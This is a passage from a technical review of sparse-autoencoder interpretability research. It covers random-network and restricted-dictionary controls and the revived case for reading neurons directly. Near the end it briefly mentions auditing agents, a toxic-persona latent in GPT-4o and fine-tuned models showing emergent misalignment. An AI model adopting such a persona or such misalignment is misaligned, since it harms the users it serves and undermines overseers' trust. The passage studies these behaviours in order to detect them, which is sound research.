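Some of the evidence against SAEs comes from tasks in which the answer was unknown. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text didn't match many of the labels in a well-known collection of sentences. Those labels were often wrong, and a vote among three language models put the error rate at 25%. A latent for punctuation also led them to a flaw in a data set that contrasted human writing with text from ChatGPT. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

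Both were discoveries in the sense that Peng and colleagues intend. But Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could have revealed the same problems. It flagged similar mislabelled sentences, and when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. They still think SAEs may have an advantage, because a single classifier identifies one broad pattern while latents can separate several.

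Auditing is also a search for something unknown, and SAEs helped the agent in AuditBench less than the best tools that sampled the model's answers did. The usefulness of SAEs therefore depends both on whether the concept is given or must be found and on whether a simpler method can also generate candidates. HypotheSAEs makes a strong case partly because it includes comparisons with such methods.

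#### Unknown to whom?

Peng and colleagues anticipate the objection that the concepts SAEs find are familiar. They reply that a concept counts as unknown if the researcher could not have named it beforehand as the answer to the research question, so even a familiar concept such as surprise qualifies.

This is a reasonable definition for social science, where a familiar idea in an unfamiliar role can be a useful finding. But it makes the claim weaker than "discover" may suggest. Even the surprise example did not depend on an SAE, since NLParam also produced the hypothesis that successful headlines have "an element of surprise", with almost the same effect. The SAE's advantage was that it also found a dozen or so other hypotheses.

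#### Concepts without a name

In HypotheSAEs, the bias of automated interpretation towards ideas that already have words applies twice, because one language model has to describe each concept and a second has to recognise it in new texts. Peng and colleagues treat a concept as something that a natural-language description can express, so a pattern that nobody can yet describe would not count as one, however well it predicted the outcome.

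They do have a reply to the related worry that latents are unreliable. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and ignore the latent. Even if the latent misses half the relevant texts, or its description is wrong, researchers can still test the hypothesis with the new labels. In detection or steering, by contrast, every error the latent makes affects the result.

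The reply works for hypotheses that reach the final test. It does not help with a concept that never had a latent, one whose latent had so many gaps that the regression did not select it, or one whose latent was poorly described. Some of the 15 hypotheses that failed in the three real data sets could have come from latents that predicted the outcome but were described wrongly.

Researchers could look for such cases by comparing how well the latent and its description predict the outcome. If the latent predicted much better, the description would be leaving something out, though the missing part may usually be ordinary. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, while its automatic description mentioned only the names of researchers and scientific authors. A better description would close that gap. A gap would be interesting if it remained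 after people had studied the latent closely and tried every description they could think of.

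## Controls with random networks, random dictionaries and single neurons

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues use this study to warn interpretability researchers, who may search through millions of latents for one that matches a concept.

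A latent can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing of the kind, and chance is only one possible reason. Text contains words and topics that almost any network will separate to some degree. The SAE is trained to find sparse parts whether or not the model uses them, and a person or language model asked to describe a handful of passages will usually find something they share. Each control removes one part of this process to test whether the result remains. Researchers have run such controls with networks that have random weights, with dictionaries that learn little, and with single neurons and no dictionary.

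### A dictionary for a shuffled network

In an early control with a random network, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of the latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but the researchers could not work out what distinguished those parts.

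Even an untrained network can produce single-token latents. It gives each token a fixed vector, called an embedding, and its random layers turn the same embedding into much the same activations every time, so an SAE can give a token such as "file" its own latent. In the shuffled network, the researchers found nothing like the latents they had studied in the trained one, and they concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone does.

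The match between what activates a latent and what the latent does is evidence that does not depend on the shuffled network. This match was tested on many latents by giving Claude a description of when each one fires and asking whether particular tokens were among those it promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

### Similar scores from trained and random transformers

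Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the control on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
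| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

They trained SAEs on several layers of each version and took 100 latents from each SAE. A large Llama model wrote a description of every latent. In the scoring test, it read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places.

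In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored little better than chance. The test could therefore detect when tokens lacked consistent embeddings, but not whether the network had been trained.

The latents help explain the scores. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent fired on the word "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Another fired on "papers" in sentences about sandpaper, proofreading and vehicle documents. A description that only names the word would predict almost perfectly when such a latent fires.

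#### Measuring abstractness

Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract latents than randomised ones, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens in its strongest examples. They used entropy, which is zero if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it falls equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. It was mostly lower in the randomised versions, where the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

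High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because latents in the noise control also fired on a wide variety of tokens, for no discernible reason. Combining entropy with the description score is more informative. In the randomised versions, latents that fired on more tokens tended to fit their descriptions worse. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

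Even this combination misses some learned structure. The latents for "the" in physics or machine learning text fire mostly on one token, so their entropy would be low, but a network has to use context to tell these uses of "the" apart. A fairer test for these latents would check whether the description predicts which occurrences of "the" activate them.

#### How both findings can be true

The two studies agree that the latents found in random networks are mainly for single tokens. Bricken and colleagues treated such latents as trivial and asked whether the others were interpretable, whereas automated scoring gives a trivial latent a perfect score if its description is accurate. The gap in automated scores between trained and random networks also depends on model size. According to Heap and colleagues, there was a gap in 2023, and they saw a similar one in their own smallest models, but it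 narrowed as the models grew.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a random network has sparse structure. The first is that the structure is already in the input. If an embedding is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. The second is that random layers create sparsity. When they passed data through small random networks, SAEs could often reconstruct the output with fewer active latents than they needed to reconstruct the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which reason matters more.

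Text may be an especially hard case for this control. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A word such as "serendipitous" is already rare and distinct in a language model's input, but a knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so a network has to compute it.

### Dictionaries that stay near their random start

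Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether the structure an SAE finds comes from the model's training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and instead restricted what the SAE could learn. Most of its results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active on each token.

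Three baselines each limited what the sparse autoencoder could learn. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values and only the encoder learned. In the second, the encoder's weights stayed fixed at random values, so chance largely determined what each latent responded to, but the latent's threshold and decoder direction could still change. In the third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

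They compared these with ordinary SAEs on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and causal editing. For interpretability, a language model used a latent's description to identify which of 100 passages activated it, when half of them did. For probing, they picked the latent that best distinguished a known concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and used it to classify new texts. For causal editing, they used labelled examples to choose a set of latents, then copied those latents' values from one word to another. A successful edit would, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still report that Parisians speak French.

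| SAE | Reconstruction (share of variance) | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baseline whose decoder stayed near its initial values scored 0.88 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Some of the baseline's latents had quite abstract descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

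#### How random the baselines are

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so in every test. The main probing score they report (0.69) comes from the baseline with a fixed decoder, and the main editing score (0.73) from the one whose decoder stayed near its initial values. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 of their statistical comparisons across layers, models and baselines, at probing in 21 of the 30, and at editing in 20.

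The most successful baseline also has considerable freedom to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction is 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times a learned direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent could reach about 0.6 with a real feature almost unrelated to its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature, but it can be useful well below that. The latent for "short" was useful with a similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction.

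Interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Two of the baselines still train the encoder, so it isn't surprising that one of them produced latents people can describe. The baseline with the random encoder is the stricter test of interpretability, and it scored clearly lower.

Each editing score averages two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. By that standard, the fixed decoder barely worked. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close to them there mainly because none of the dictionaries edited facts well.

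The study still shows that common measures are bad at distinguishing good dictionaries from poor ones. Probing is the clearest example. With a random decoder or a random encoder, one latent out of 73,728 identified a concept nearly as well as the best latent of a trained SAE. As with the salmon, a search through enough candidates will find one that fits. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

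They chose the third baseline because they noticed that, after 5% of the steps in ordinary training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, although most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. By the end of training it explained 86%. If directions tend to settle near where they begin, that would help explain why Paulo and Belrose found such different latents after changing only the random seed.

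#### Recovering directions that researchers planted

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present in each vector. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones, then counted how many of the true directions it found.

When every direction was equally common, three SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, which keeps exactly the K largest strengths on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were far more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

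A good reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE has found the right features. The percentages may not carry over to language models. The artificial features are independent, which should make them easier to separate, but 20 active directions in 100 dimensions interfere with one another more than 160 would in Gemma's 2,304. The fourth design's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one.

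The bias towards common directions is more likely to hold generally, because it agrees with the theory of Peng and colleagues and with the lack of features for some London boroughs in the dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. This bias makes discovery harder, since an unfamiliar structure is more likely to be rare.

### Which discoveries the controls weaken

The controls most weaken claims supported only by a clear description, a high automated score or a good match with a known concept. Most entries in public catalogues of latents have no other support. A latent with a convincing description might track a single word that any network would represent separately, or it might be one of many directions that would fit the description equally well.

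The evidence is stronger for latents that generalise widely. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responded to photographs and to text in several languages, which no consistent token embedding could produce. This is good evidence that the *model* learned something general about the bridge, but weaker evidence that it has a unit with exactly that latent's boundaries, because a restricted dictionary applied to the same trained network can also have abstract latents.

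Interventions on a trained model provide evidence unavailable from a random network, whose output is meaningless whatever its latents do. For example, text statistics alone can produce the weekday circle, and random layers on top of trained embeddings might preserve it, so finding the circle in a later layer is little evidence of what the model computes. But when Engels and colleagues moved Monday to Thursday's position, the model's answers changed accordingly. Interventions also support the findings of a toxic-persona latent in GPT-4o and of first-letter information in the latent for "short".

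The editing results from restricted dictionaries show that interventions need their own controls. Activation vectors contain a lot of information, and a set of latents chosen with labels can transfer some of it even if the individual latents are poor. This is less likely to explain the result of an experiment that uses one latent, or a plane found without labels. The evidence is stronger still if other directions of the same strength don't produce the effect. Anthropic made that comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that suppressing randomly chosen latents caused no misbehaviour.

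The hypotheses about headlines and speeches are mostly safe because their final test does not use the latents. A random dictionary would still be a useful control in that study. If it produced nearly as many successful hypotheses, the success would be due to the embeddings and the language model that wrote the descriptions.

### If most neurons already have one job

Neurons are a natural comparison because they are part of the model, so no sparsity penalty has shaped them afterwards. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the comparison strongly favoured SAEs. Neurons were much harder to interpret, and none resembled the SAE's latent for Hebrew script. The best-matching neuron had a correlation of only 0.1 with that latent, and no neuron in the model had Hebrew among its strongest examples. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, DNA accounted for only a tiny part of the best-matching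 neuron's activity.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In the audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Much of the early evidence for neurons with several unrelated jobs came from the image model InceptionV1, where researchers could interpret almost nothing in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, using the same data and model size, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

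On this account, a neuron that looks mixed usually started with one idea and expanded to related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weight weak activity gets. Bricken and colleagues sampled evenly, which gave weak activity full weight. Cammarata considers weak activity less important and estimates, from small samples, that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activity is counted. The change since 2023 therefore reflects different standards as well as different models and better tools.

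*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to discount weak activity. In a related Qwen model, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to tell apart than near misses. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

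#### What a neuron adds to the model

Shone and Dunlap instead ask what a neuron contributes when it fires. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by its activity. They read these directions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. From the prompts alone, the neuron appears to do two unrelated jobs. An automated description based on the text that activates it does not mention the name.

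Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once is compatible with the earlier finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can do different things at different times without mixing them. Their finding also suggests that some latents may have misleading names, since researchers usually name latents from the text that activates them.

#### What a dictionary still adds

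If these results hold up, the original case for SAEs is weaker than it seemed in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used them to trace how a model reaches an answer. Using neurons requires no second training run, and they are fixed for a given model, whereas SAE latents can vary with the random seed used to train the SAE.

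The 2023 work supports the use of dictionaries by showing that a concept can lack a neuron of its own. The Hebrew latent combined small contributions from many neurons, so somebody reading the neurons one at a time would not have found it. Shone and Dunlap's results partly support this defence, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They answer that these neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a person can still read how the model recalls the fact. Even so, a latent that combines the neurons would save a good deal of work.

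Larger models also require reading more neurons per token. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Tigges and colleagues' model kept only 7.8% of the neurons it had selected for each token, so it may be an unusually favourable case. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents on an average token, though their reconstructions were incomplete.

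Many of the best-known SAE findings also come from the residual stream. The weekday circles and the toxic-persona latent, for example, are patterns in the stream as a whole. A list of neurons shows what each one adds to the stream but does not directly describe the total. Interpretable neurons might offer another way to find such patterns, but they would not make the patterns less real.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire work, points out that how interpretable neurons look may depend on the text researchers use to study them. An auditor cares most about unusual situations, where a neuron could have a different function from the one it has in ordinary text. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether Goodfire's findings apply to closed models.

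Early results from using neurons in practical work are good but mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods. Neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Wang and colleagues had used an SAE to reach a similar conclusion about GPT-4o.
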